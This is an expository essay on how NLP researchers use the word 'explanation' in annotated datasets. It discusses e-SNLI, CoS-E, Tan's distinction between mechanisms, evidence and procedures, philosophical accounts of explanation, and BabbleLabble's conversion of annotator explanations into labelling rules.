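# The meanings of "explanation" in NLP and AI, and the confusions they cause in datasets

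## What explanation datasets contain and why the word is ambiguous

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. Much of the field depends on collections of examples paired with answers, called labels. A film review might be labelled "positive" or "negative", and a question about an article might be labelled with the phrase that answers it. The people who supply labels are called annotators. Some are experts or students, and many are crowd workers whom researchers pay per task through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers use the labelled examples to train a model, which then predicts labels for new texts. A model that chooses among a fixed set of labels is called a classifier.

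A label alone carries little information. The label "negative" on a review, for example, does not record the reasons for that judgment. Researchers have therefore asked annotators for more than labels, producing explanation datasets, in which each labelled example comes with something called an explanation.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) is one of the largest explanation datasets. It builds on an existing corpus of about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair is labelled according to whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", so the label is "contradiction". The 6,325 crowd workers saw both sentences and the label. They first highlighted the words they considered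 essential to the label, then wrote a sentence that reused at least half of those words. For the adult with the stick, a worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The dataset therefore contains both highlighted words and written sentences, and later researchers have used both as explanations.

### Three formats and three uses

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 explanation datasets and sorted them by format. A highlight marks words, phrases or sentences in the input, the text to be labeled. (Many authors call highlights "rationales", though some also use that word for written explanations.) A free-text explanation is a justification in the annotator's own words, and it can include facts that the input lacks. In one e-SNLI pair, a dog runs on a track in the premise and around "his yard" in the hypothesis. The free-text explanation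 is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, which a highlight could not express because neither sentence states it. A structured explanation is also in words, but the annotator writes or assembles it under fixed constraints. In WorldTree, a set of elementary-school science questions, each explanation is a chain of single-sentence facts (6.3 on average) linked by shared words.

The review's tables have 24 entries for highlights, 27 for free text and 14 for structured explanations. These 65 entries cover 62 separate datasets, because e-SNLI and both versions of the common-sense question set CoS-E appear under both highlights and free text. Some datasets have fewer than 100 examples. People supplied the explanations in more than 90% of the datasets, and all but one of the datasets are in English.

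Both of those last facts are becoming outdated. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists hate-speech datasets with human highlights in Vietnamese, Brazilian Portuguese and Persian. Because annotators are expensive, *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) used the language model GPT-3.5 to write explanations for training sets of 20,000 examples each, and kept only the explanations that led to the correct answer. The formats have lasted better. The review's companion website, ExNLP Datasets, takes new entries and still groups them under the same three headings.

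Some of these "explanations" come from data collected for purposes other than answering a why-question. The highlights in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, are sentences that its makers collected to check that each question needed more than one sentence to answer. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank holds crowd workers' sentiment ratings for phrases from film reviews; researchers later merged the phrases whose sentiment matched the whole review's label and treated the result as a highlight. More recently, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) derived highlights from the same treebank and took others from a dataset in which annotators had marked which words belonged to an argument.

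Wiegreffe and Marasović found that researchers use explanation datasets in three ways: to supplement labels with an extra training signal, in the hope of more accurate predictions; to train models to produce explanations alongside their answers; and to score models' explanations by comparing them with the human ones.

Camburu and colleagues trained a model to explain its own predictions. It labeled 83.96% of pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same design without explanations. But when they read its explanations for the first 100 test pairs, they found that only about 35% of those accompanying a correct label were right. The problem was not visible in BLEU scores, which measure overlap in word sequences. Against the same two human references, the model's explanations scored 22.40 and a third human annotator's scored 22.51. The team concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task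 and continued judging explanations by hand. Researchers still score explanations against human annotations, though with highlights they compare marked words rather than phrasing. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software framework for comparing explanation methods, includes human highlights for film reviews, hate speech and e-SNLI to measure how well a model's explanations align with human reasoning.

An explanation used as a training signal only has to raise accuracy, whatever it contains, but one used as an answer key has to be correct and answer the same question as the reply being scored.

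### One question for every dataset

Wiegreffe and Marasović write that the explanations in all these datasets answer, explicitly or implicitly, the question "why is [input] assigned [label]?" The passive wording leaves out who assigned the label. It could be the annotator who chose it or a model that predicted it, and the two may have assigned it for quite different reasons.

They also borrow the psychologist Denis Hilton's description of explaining as a three-place relation, in which someone explains something to someone. Tim Miller quotes Hilton at length in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation. Hilton separated working out why something happened from conveying it to another person. On this view, conveying it is a conversation, and it succeeds only if it answers the question the other person asked. An event has many causes,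 and most of them are irrelevant to any particular listener, so a true statement of a cause can still be a poor explanation.

In a dataset, the annotator is Hilton's explainer and the label is what is explained, but the recipient is harder to identify. Camburu and colleagues wanted explanations that make sense without the sentence pair, and preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women." That suits a human reader who cannot see the pair. In practice, the recipient is often a training algorithm or a scoring script, so the explanation does not answer a question from its recipient.

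### Tan's thesis

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, doubts that the datasets all answer the same question. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2022) argues that NLP researchers use the word "explanation" for things with different properties, then treat those things as another set of uniform labels. One benchmark Tan criticizes is ERASER, whose public leaderboard ranks models partly by their agreement with human explanations. In Tan's view, using human explanations this way assumes that people can give valid explanations and that all of those explanations can serve equally well as correct answers.

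Tan distinguishes three kinds of content in explanations. A proximal mechanism is a partial account of how the label follows from the text. Evidence consists of the parts of the input that support the label, without an account of how they do so. A procedure is a rule or series of steps that someone can follow to reach the label.

The scheme adapts one by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. Tan concludes from it that evidence alone does not explain, and that psychologists do not count procedures as explanations either. Tan also doubts that all annotators answer the same question, or that people who can supply a label can always say what justifies it. Tan bases the argument on psychology and on the instructions that dataset makers gave their annotators. Tan ran no experiment, so where a dataset belongs in the scheme is a matter of judgement, and Tan concedes that in question answering the difference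 between a mechanism and a procedure can be subtle.

### Five replies to "why this label?"

Suppose the invented sentence "Ana Ruiz and her husband Tom Lee attended the opening" has the label "married" for the two names. The task is real. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, showed annotators news sentences with two names highlighted and asked whether each sentence suggested that the two people were spouses. Suppose also that a classifier has given the Ruiz and Lee sentence the same label, and that its user works in a bank's compliance department. Someone asks why the label is "married". Here are five reasonable replies.

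| Reply | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz and **her husband** Tom Lee attended the opening. | Which words support the label? |
| "Her" refers to Ana Ruiz and "husband" describes Tom Lee. A woman's husband is the man she is married to, so the two are married. | How does the label follow from the sentence? |
| If the words "her husband" stand between two names, choose "married". | How can someone reach the label, here and in other sentences? |
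| The words "her husband" activated a feature inside the classifier, which raised the score for "married" above the score for "not married". | What in the classifier produced this output? |
| The system has found a client's likely spouse, so check whether the bank's rules on family members apply to Tom Lee. | What does this output mean for the person using it? |

The marked words are evidence in Tan's sense, the account of "her" and "husband" is a proximal mechanism, and the rule is a procedure. None of the three requires a classifier.

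Explanations in the same format can contain different kinds of content. An annotator with an empty text box could type the evidence ("it says 'her husband'"), the account, or the rule. All three would be free text, but only the account would say how the words bear on the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović list both e-SNLI and the marriage data of Hancock and colleagues as free text, whereas Tan puts e-SNLI under proximal mechanisms and the marriage data under procedures. One of Hancock's annotators justified a label with "the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2", a procedure that a computer can carry out without any notion of marriage. Annotators can also enter evidence in a text box. In a study of web search, Mucahid Kutlu and colleagues asked workers to copy and paste two or three sentences from a page to support their decision about its relevance. Structured explanations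 also differ in content, since Tan counts some chains of facts as mechanisms and some step-by-step decompositions of a question as procedures.

Highlights are the exception, because marking words can only record evidence. But the same highlights can reflect different reasoning. *LiTEx* (2025) describes an e-SNLI pair for which two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One reasoned that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. The study sorted the written explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI pairs into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, logical conflict and factual knowledge. For 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one kind, even though they all defended the same label. One person did the main sorting, and a second person agreed closely on a separate sample.

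Annotators who are given a text box for their explanation may also write something that fits none of Tan's three kinds of content. Tan quotes an e-SNLI pair in which the hypothesis is "Men are attending a festival" and the explanation only restates it: "The men are attending the festival."

### What a reply explains

The replies about the classifier and its user differ from the others in a more basic way, in their explanandum, which is philosophers' term for the thing being explained. NAACL's 2024 tutorial *Explanation in the Era of LLMs*, whose presenters included Tan, Wiegreffe and Marasović, illustrates the term with the question "Why is the sky turning dark?" The darkening sky is the explanandum, and the setting sun is the reason. In the Ruiz and Lee example, the marked words, the account and the rule all concern why the label is correct or how to arrive at it. The reply about the internal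 feature explains the model's output. The reply to the compliance officer also starts from that output but concerns its significance for a purpose, and researchers disagree over whether to call that explanation or interpretation.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chacha Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the true label from the model's output by describing two boundaries. The task boundary separates inputs whose true label is positive from those whose true label is negative, while the model boundary determines the model's predictions. The two coincide only if the model is perfect. When the true label and the prediction differ, an explanation of the correct label cannot also explain the prediction.

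The explanation of why a label is correct can differ from the explanation of why a classifier predicted it, even when the prediction is right. Camburu and colleagues recall a classifier that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, using words from the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host". A person's explanation of why each text deserved its label, however good, would not have shown how the classifier made its predictions. Similarly, a marriage classifier might have learned that two names with "and" between them usually belong to a couple. The reply about the internal feature would then be false, while the marked words and the account of "her husband" would still hold.

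All five replies can be true at once, and which one is wanted depends on who is asking and why. Some recent definitions take this into account. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a member of some target group understand an explanandum, in a given context and with a given goal. *GFGE* (2026) ties an explanation to a question, which may be about a reason, a contrast or a general pattern, among other things. Neither definition has ended the disagreement about the word. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) calls the search for a "good" explanation an ill-defined problem, because the answer changes with the recipient, the goal and the circumstances.

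Explanations can conflict when they answer the same question. If one engineer says that the classifier relied on "her husband" and another says that it relied only on "and", at least one of them is wrong. They would have to examine the classifier to find out which, because an annotator's highlight would not show which words the classifier used.

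## Accounts of how a label follows from a text

Tan uses the term "proximal mechanisms" for accounts that explain "how to infer the label from the text". They are proximal, or near, because they cover the steps closest to the label and leave out what lies behind those steps. Tan thinks they come closest to what people intuitively expect of an explanation but can be difficult to collect.

### Aristotle's four causes

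Tan adapted the scheme from Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), a review of psychological research that lists Aristotle's four kinds of answer to a why-question. Aristotle called all of them causes, although only one is a cause in the modern sense. For example, the answer to why there is a house on a plot of land could be the builders who put it up (the efficient cause), the family it is meant to shelter (the final cause), the layout that makes it a house and not a heap of bricks (the formal cause) or the bricks (the material cause).

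Psychologists have mostly studied efficient causes, but Lombrozo reports evidence that people also understand things through final causes (what a thing is for) and formal causes (what kind of thing it is). Children claim that mountains are for climbing, while adults accept a purpose as an explanation mainly where it helped bring the thing about, as with tools. People also find it natural to say that a carrot is crunchy because it is a carrot, but not that a car has a radio because it is a car, even when they judge the two properties equally common.

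Tan matches the proximal mechanism to the efficient cause, because it is what leads from the text to the label, much as lightning leads to a forest fire. Tan relates procedures to the formal cause, and finds final and material causes less relevant to NLP. Tan's example of a final cause, that someone provided the label to train a classifier, is equally true of every training example, so it cannot explain why one review is "positive" and another "negative". A material cause cannot explain the difference either, because both reviews consist of words.

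Purposes do appear in explanations when a question is about everyday objects. One question in the common-sense dataset CoS-E asks where a man put his food before a long hike. The annotator explained the answer "backpack" by writing "Backpacks are used on hikes," which gives the purpose of the backpack rather than of the label.

### Explanation as proof

Some philosophers have required much more of an explanation. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular conditions in which it happened. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The conditions include the glass tube, the mercury in it and the hot water outside, and the laws concern how glass and mercury conduct heat and expand. Together they imply that the glass expands first,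 which makes room for the mercury to fall.

AI researchers built programs on a similar idea in the 1980s. In explanation-based learning, which Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli described in 1986, a program receives a concept, one example of it and a set of general rules called a domain theory. Its "explanation" is a proof, using those rules, that the example fits the concept. Suppose the rules define a cup as a liftable, stable, open vessel, and the example is a red, lightweight object with an owner, a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-facing hollow. The program proves that the object is liftable because it is light and has a handle, stable because its bottom is flat, and open because of the hollow. The proof doesn't use the colour or the owner, so the program discards them and keeps the rest as a general description of a cup.

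According to Lombrozo, people do something similar. Someone who explains a forest fire by lightning treats the lightning as relevant and ignores that the fire broke out on a Tuesday. This helps them judge where the next fire might start. Some NLP research also still holds to the ideal of a complete proof. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) proposes formal proofs as explanations for sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI.

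A missing premise makes a proof fail. Tan's proximal mechanisms are partial by definition, so they need a more lenient standard.

### What the album example leaves unsaid

Tan wrote an explanation of this kind for an example from a fact-checking dataset whose labels record whether a text supports or refutes a claim. The text identifies *No Way Out* as the debut studio album of the rapper Puff Daddy, then continues, "It was released on July 1, 1997". The claim is that the album came out in 1997, and the label is "supports".

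Tan's explanation has two steps. Tan first identifies "It" as the album, then describes the date as a temporal modifier that belongs to "release". From these Tan infers that 1997 was the year of the album's release. Turning this into a proof would take at least the following additions:

- "It" refers to the album and not to the record company or anything else in the text.
- A temporal modifier gives the time at which something happened.
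- "1997" is the name of a year, and July 1, 1997 is a day in that year.
- Whatever happens on a day happens in the year that contains the day.
- The album had one release, so 1997 was *the* year and not one of several.
- A text supports a claim if the claim follows from it.

Tan mentions some of these gaps, such as the missing definitions of "year" and "temporal modifier", and adds that the explanation omits the axioms of logic. Every explanation has to leave something to the reader. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that anyone who writes down the rule behind each step as a further premise will need another rule to apply that premise, and so on without end.

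Even for the short version, Tan had to number the sentences before explaining how they fitted together, and took this as a sign that writing explanations is not trivial.

### When missing steps are harmless

An omission does no harm when the missing step is true and the reader can supply it. Someone who blames a forest fire on lightning does not mention oxygen, or the general fact that lightning can start fires. Lombrozo observes that explanations often contain more prior knowledge than their wording shows. Readers of Tan's explanation don't need to be told that 1997 is a year, and including this would only make it tedious.

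It is harder to judge which facts readers can supply when the facts are less widely known. In an example from *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024), a language model rejected the claim that all atoms of an element have the same mass, explaining that they can have different numbers of neutrons. Two annotators noted that this explanation relies on the unstated fact that neutrons have mass. A third thought it was sufficient because readers would know that fact or infer it from the answer. In a preliminary study, annotators disagreed so much about unstated common knowledge that the researchers dropped the category.

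A program may be unable to fill a gap that a person would hardly notice. For example, an explanation-based learner could not finish the proof about the album without a rule connecting days to years.

Some explanations fail to support the label, which is a worse problem than a missing step. Tan quotes an e-SNLI pair in which the premise describes several bikers on a stone road with spectators watching. The hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road, which the premise already states. The annotator instead explained that the spectators imply a bike competition. Even if they do, a competition does not imply a stone road, and the hypothesis does not mention a competition.

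### Repetition and templates in e-SNLI

In the e-SNLI instructions, Camburu and colleagues came close to asking workers for proximal mechanisms. They required each explanation to include some words that the worker had not highlighted, because they believed that a correct explanation must "articulate a link between the keywords". For entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise, while one relevant point was enough for neutral and contradiction.

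Many workers repeated the sentences instead. Tan criticizes the explanation "The men are attending the festival", written for a premise about men who appear to be attending a gay pride festival. The worker could have pointed out that a gay pride festival is a festival. Often the hypothesis only leaves out some of the premise's words, so there is even less to explain. Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 19.55% for entailment, against 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions. They attributed the higher rate for entailment to hypotheses that nearly repeated the premise and to workers who saved time by justifying only one part of the hypothesis.

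To remove the least informative explanations, they compiled 56 templates, such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", with the full sentences in the slots. They searched the dataset for explanations within ten character edits of a template, which made up 11% of the total, and had workers redo them. *NILE* (2020), which introduced a system that generates explanations for sentence pairs, later filtered the data again by dropping every training example whose explanation contained the entire premise or hypothesis, leaving about 532,000 examples.

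Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, found by hand that most explanations in the rewritten e-SNLI dataset still fit one of 28 templates: 13 for entailment ("X is a type of Y"), 6 for neutral pairs ("not all X are Y") and 9 for contradictions ("X is the opposite of Y"). They then tried to reverse each explanation that a model trained on e-SNLI had produced for the test pairs, either by removing a "not" or by swapping in another label's template. Only 2.6% of the pairs had an explanation to which neither method applied.

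These 28 templates are not a subset of the original 56. "Implies" appears on both lists, but the earlier template has two whole sentences in its slots and the later one has only the key elements. "A dog is in the park implies an animal is in the park" only repeats the two sentences, while "dog implies animal" at least identifies the relation on which the label depends.

Wiegreffe and Marasović object to discarding explanations merely because they look like templates. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues had described these templates as a natural consequence of the task and the sentence pairs, since nobody had told workers to use them. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise dataset makers to run a pilot study first and include in the instructions any structure that emerges.

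Their argument is convincing for pairs that depend on the meaning of a word or two. If the premise mentions a violin and the hypothesis an instrument, "a violin is an instrument" is enough, and a more original sentence would not be better. But a pattern may be common partly because of how researchers built the dataset. For e-SNLI, crowd workers had to invent a hypothesis for each label from the caption of a photograph, and longer or more varied texts might call for other kinds of explanation.

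A drawback of templates is that they reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the human explanations without the sentence pairs, and it predicted the label with 96.83% accuracy. This accuracy doesn't mean the explanations are good, because a worker who writes "just because X doesn't mean Y" reveals that the label is "neutral", whatever X and Y are. A sound explanation, on the other hand, may not reveal its label. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

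### Irrelevant explanations in CoS-E

Explanations in CoS-E had to meet fewer constraints. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, showed crowd workers a multiple-choice question with its correct answer and asked why that answer was the most appropriate. Workers had to highlight part of the question and write at least four words. Rajani and colleagues collected one explanation per question and replaced those that said only that an answer was the one correct or obvious option.

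Some of the explanations are proximal mechanisms. For a question about a drunk man whom people could not understand, the explanation for the answer "slurred speech" is "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." Other workers argued against the wrong answers, which is a legitimate way to reach the right one if exactly one choice is correct, but Rajani and colleagues took it as a sign that people found many of the questions hard to reason about.

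Many explanations do not show how the label follows from the text. In CoS-E v1.11, the version with five answer choices per question, Wiegreffe and Marasović found the sentence "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" attached to 529 different examples, nearly 5% of the dataset. They suspect that a single annotator was responsible. The sentence is true and might help with a question about where to find a river, but it cannot explain the answers to all 529 examples.

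Other researchers have found problems throughout CoS-E. For *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), one researcher read all the explanations in the development set (the part reserved for tuning models) of v1.11 and concluded that 88.45% added no background knowledge. For *COPA-SSE* (2022), another researcher read 1,200 CoS-E explanations and found only a small fraction acceptable in relevance and thoroughness. Each finding depends on one person's judgement, but the two agree. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) cites an earlier finding that newly written explanations shared very few word sequences with the originals. This evidence is weaker because two good explanations of the same answer can also differ in wording. A later dataset, ECQA, covers the same questions with explanations that address every answer choice.

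Poor explanations can still be useful training data. Adding the v1.11 explanations during training raised a model's test accuracy from 56.7% to 58.2%. This small gain does not show that the explanations contained mechanisms, since any words associated with the right answers could have helped the model.

### Are the explanations valid arguments?

Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, held explanations to a standard close to that of Hempel and Oppenheim. They examined entailment pairs from e-SNLI and science questions from WorldTree and QASC, where each QASC explanation consists of two facts. They rewrote each example as an argument. The premises were the explanation and either the first sentence of the e-SNLI pair or any background given in the science question. The conclusion was the e-SNLI hypothesis or the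 science question completed with its correct answer. They then translated the sentences into formal logic and checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

One WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is *not* affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is inherited, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. This leaves open whether the environment also affects inherited characteristics, although the explanation sounds complete. The researchers charitably read the last fact as "affects *only* acquired characteristics". Even then the argument had a gap, because the question is about *changes* in the environment and the explanation is about the environment itself. They classified the example as missing a plausible premise.

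The table gives the percentage of explanations in each class.

| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 12.24 | 17.65 | 31.37 |
| Valid, some premises redundant | 26.53 | 7.84 | 31.37 |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would repair it | 38.78 | 21.57 | 17.65 |
| Invalid because of a logical error | 6.12 | 17.65 | 9.80 |
| No discernible argument | 16.33 | 35.29 | 9.80 |

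On average, 57.66% of the explanations were invalid, and Valentino and colleagues concluded that most human explanations in such datasets are not valid arguments. The figures are rough, so differences of a few points mean little. The two researchers who classified the explanations chose the same class for 72% of the examples that both of them saw. They describe samples of 100 examples per dataset, but the percentages match whole numbers of explanations only if the totals were 49 for WorldTree and 51 for the others, or multiples of those.

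Strict validity is also the wrong test for a proximal mechanism because it rejects explanations like the bean-plant one, which most readers could complete without noticing a gap. If explanations that need only a plausible added premise are accepted, the average failure rate falls to about 32%, while QASC's is still 53%. One QASC explanation for why chordates belong with vertebrates is that both have a closed circulatory system, but two groups can share a trait without belonging together.

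The test is also too lenient in one respect, because any statement follows from itself. An explanation that repeats the hypothesis therefore produces a valid argument with a redundant premise. Valentino and colleagues found many such repetitions in e-SNLI, and nearly a third of their sample fell into the class of valid arguments with redundant premises. One worker explained that people were bandaging an injured head by writing that people were bandaging an injured head wound. This argument is valid, but it explains almost nothing about how the label follows.

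A valid argument can also fail to rule out the other answers. In 49% of the QASC sample and 27% of the WorldTree sample, the researchers found more than one plausible answer and nothing in the explanation that favoured the correct one. They attributed this partly to QASC's wrong answers, which a program had chosen to be difficult for language models and some of which were defensible.

### Reasons or causes?

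Tan's term "proximal causal mechanisms" is open to objection. When one sentence entails another, the first gives a reason to accept the second but does not cause anything to happen to it. Lightning starts a fire at a particular time and place, whereas "A woman is in the park" would entail "A person is in the park" even if nobody had ever read either sentence.

In the album example, Tan's explanation shows why "supports" is the correct label, given what the sentences mean. It does not describe any of the causal processes involved. Decisions at the record company led to a release in 1997, reading the date presumably led an annotator to choose "supports", and a series of computations would lead a classifier to the same output.

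A well-known criticism of Hempel and Oppenheim uses the example of a flagpole. Anyone can calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Philosophers concluded that a deduction is not enough to explain an event. It may still be enough to justify a label: if a text gives the shadow's length and the sun's angle, and the claim is that the pole is ten metres tall, the calculation justifies the label "supports".

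The match with Aristotle's efficient cause is therefore loose. "A violin is an instrument" appeals to the kind of thing a violin is, which is closer to the formal explanation of why a carrot is crunchy. The CoS-E explanation about drunkenness states a cause of the man's slurred speech, not of the label. Tan could reply that an annotator's explanation retraces the steps that led the annotator to the label, and that those steps are causes. The explanation would then be a report about the annotator's mind, which could be false even when the argument is sound, and it is doubtful whether people can give such reports reliably. Lombrozo lists as an open question whether there are genuinely noncausal explanations, and entailment looks like a good candidate.

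Tan's category remains useful without the word "causal". Tan's other phrase, "how to infer the label from the text", describes an argument and distinguishes an account of how the words bear on the label from the words alone. It also suggests a practical test. An explanation passes if a competent reader, adding only obvious truths, could follow it from the text to the label and learn which step mattered. "A violin is an instrument" passes. A restated hypothesis fails because it adds no step, and the sentence about rivers fails because it is irrelevant to the question.

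## Instructions for reaching a label

The explanation "a violin is an instrument" connects the sentence pair to the label and tells the reader why the label is right. Some explanations are just as easy to follow but don't tell the reader why the label is right. Tan calls these procedures, or rules for reaching a label. Tan's example comes from the marriage data of Hancock and colleagues. A news sentence reports that "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen" were seen in New York, and the explanation for the label "true" is that the words "and his wife" are between person 1 and person 2.

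Tan considers procedures more explicit and less ambiguous than proximal mechanisms. A programmer could turn the rule about "and his wife" into a working search for married couples, but couldn't easily do the same with Tan's account of the album released in 1997. But only some tasks allow procedures; nobody has a short list of steps for deciding whether a joke is funny, for example.

### Knowing how to use a cash machine

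Tan's main reason for separating procedures from explanations comes from the psychologist Frank Keil. In a 2006 review of research on explanation, Keil wrote that knowing how to operate a cash machine, or make an international phone call, might not involve any understanding of how either system works. A customer can insert a card, type a number, choose an amount and take the money, and teach a friend to do the same, without either of them knowing how the machine contacts the bank. If an explanation has to produce an understanding of how something works, this list of steps is not an explanation.

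Keil's "might not" is cautious. The example shows that someone can know a procedure without understanding the system, but not that procedures never convey any understanding. An attentive reader learns something about toasters, for example, from an instruction to unplug one before poking a fork into it.

The philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. The more of these questions people can answer, the deeper their understanding. By this standard, the customer at the cash machine understands a little, knowing that a wrong number will produce no money but perhaps not what would happen if the connection to the bank failed halfway through. Ylikoski makes the same point about computer users, who all understand something about their machines even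 though most have no idea how the software works internally. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) likewise counts procedural knowledge as part of the understanding that explanations in explainable AI are meant to produce.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people can understand different things about the same machine. The customer understands how to get money, and someone who knows the rule about "and his wife" understands how to get a label. Tan's exclusion of procedures is reasonable if an explanation has to show why the label is right, but it would be too strict if anything that increased understanding counted as an explanation.

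### How well people judge what they know

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Keil found experimental evidence for two kinds of knowledge. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their design. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They re-rated their knowledge along the way.

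According to Ylikoski, in several studies participants' ratings of their own understanding dropped sharply with each re-rating, and participants were often shocked by their ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report that the illusion was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, and much weaker for facts, such as national capitals, and for the plots of films. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes the illusion only as larger for mechanisms than for tasks like making an international call.

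Ylikoski lists four causes that Keil suggested for the illusion. People may confuse what they can see in an object with what they know about it. Understanding one level of a machine, such as what brakes do, can feel like understanding the levels below it. An explanation has no obvious end point, so people find it hard to test their own understanding. People also rarely explain devices, so they have little experience of succeeding or failing at it. Cooking pasta differs in at least the last two ways, because a cook knows when the pasta is done and has probably made it before.

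Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that the wording of the first question partly caused the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil had asked people how well they understood each device, and someone might rate their understanding of a zipper highly because they know what it does. In a new experiment, 83 students rated 15 objects and explained two, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some rated their general understanding, while others rated only their understanding of the physical workings. The narrower question eliminated the illusion for the pump and reduced it for the zipper. The combined analysis covers 131 ratings from the 83 students, so it apparently treats two ratings by the same person as independent, which overstates its certainty. But the effect also appeared for each device separately.

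Everyday English has the same ambiguity. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not a lesson on radio waves. An annotator asked to explain a label could reasonably assume that the request is also for instructions and supply a rule.

The experiments show that people judge their knowledge of steps much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms. This is good evidence that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but it doesn't show that people know steps better, since a bad cook can accurately judge their own cooking as bad. The experiments also tell us little about text labels. People can use a can opener every day without noticing how it works, whereas an annotator has the whole text on the screen and usually knows what "husband" means.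 Someone who cannot explain how a zipper works may have no trouble explaining why a sentence suggests a marriage.

### Running explanations as programs

In 2018 Hancock and colleagues built BabbleLabble, a system that converted annotators' explanations into programs. An annotator read a sentence, labelled it and gave a reason in one sentence. The annotators had a list of expressions the system could handle, such as "X is within five words of Y".

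A parser, a program that analyses sentences, translated each reason into labelling functions, which are small programs that return "true" or "false" for any sentence, or abstain. The parser used 200 hand-written templates and returned every translation it could find. From 30 explanations in the marriage task, it produced 156 functions, of which only 10% were correct translations.

The system then discarded any function that gave the wrong label for the sentence the annotator had been explaining. For example, "right before" can mean "immediately before", but the parser might also read "right" as a direction, and that reading failed on the original sentence. The system also removed functions that gave every sentence the same label or duplicated another function, and kept only the most specific one from each explanation. In the marriage task, 19 functions remained, and 84% were correct translations.

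The researchers ran these functions on 22,195 unlabelled examples. Where the functions disagreed, the system used their agreements and conflicts to estimate how reliable each one was, without needing true labels, and combined their answers into a probability for each example. The researchers then trained an ordinary classifier on the results, and it could pick up clues that the explanations had not mentioned. In a second task, which asked whether a sentence suggested that a chemical causes a disease, the classifier gave great weight to the words "could produce a" between the names of the chemical and the disease.

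The table compares 30 explanations with ordinary labels. In the protein task, annotators judged whether a kinase, a type of enzyme, acts on a given protein. Results are F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of a classifier's "true" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Task | F1 with 30 explanations | F1 with 30 labels | Results with more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
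| Marriage | 50.1 | 15.5 | 41.8 with 3,000; 55.0 with 10,000 |
| Chemical and disease | 42.3 | 32.1 | 41.9 with 1,000; 44.5 with 3,000 |
| Protein and kinase | 47.3 | 39.3 | 46.8 with 150; 51.0 with 300 |

Hancock and colleagues concluded that explanations made training 5 to 100 times faster. Those factors compare the number of explanations with the number of labels, but writing an explanation took twice as long as assigning a label, so the speedup in annotators' time was about half as large. The team had also collected 500 explanations of marriage labels from crowd workers to help design the templates. Even so, 30 explanations improved the marriage classifier more than 3,000 labels did.

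The benefit depended on running the explanations as rules. When the researchers instead gave the classifier the rules as extra features of each example, the average F1 score fell from 46.6 to 37.1. Accurate translation mattered much less, since replacing the parser's output with perfect handmade translations raised the average by only 0.2.

BabbleLabble did not need an account of why a label was right. In the disease task, the "explanations" began as labelling functions that earlier researchers had written in Python, not as anyone's reasons for a label. Someone translated the functions into English, and BabbleLabble turned them back into code. In the protein task, one annotator justified the label "false" by pointing out that there were two commas between the protein and the kinase, with fewer than 30 characters between them. The commas may well have indicated that the sentence was listing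 molecules, but they have no effect on how proteins behave.

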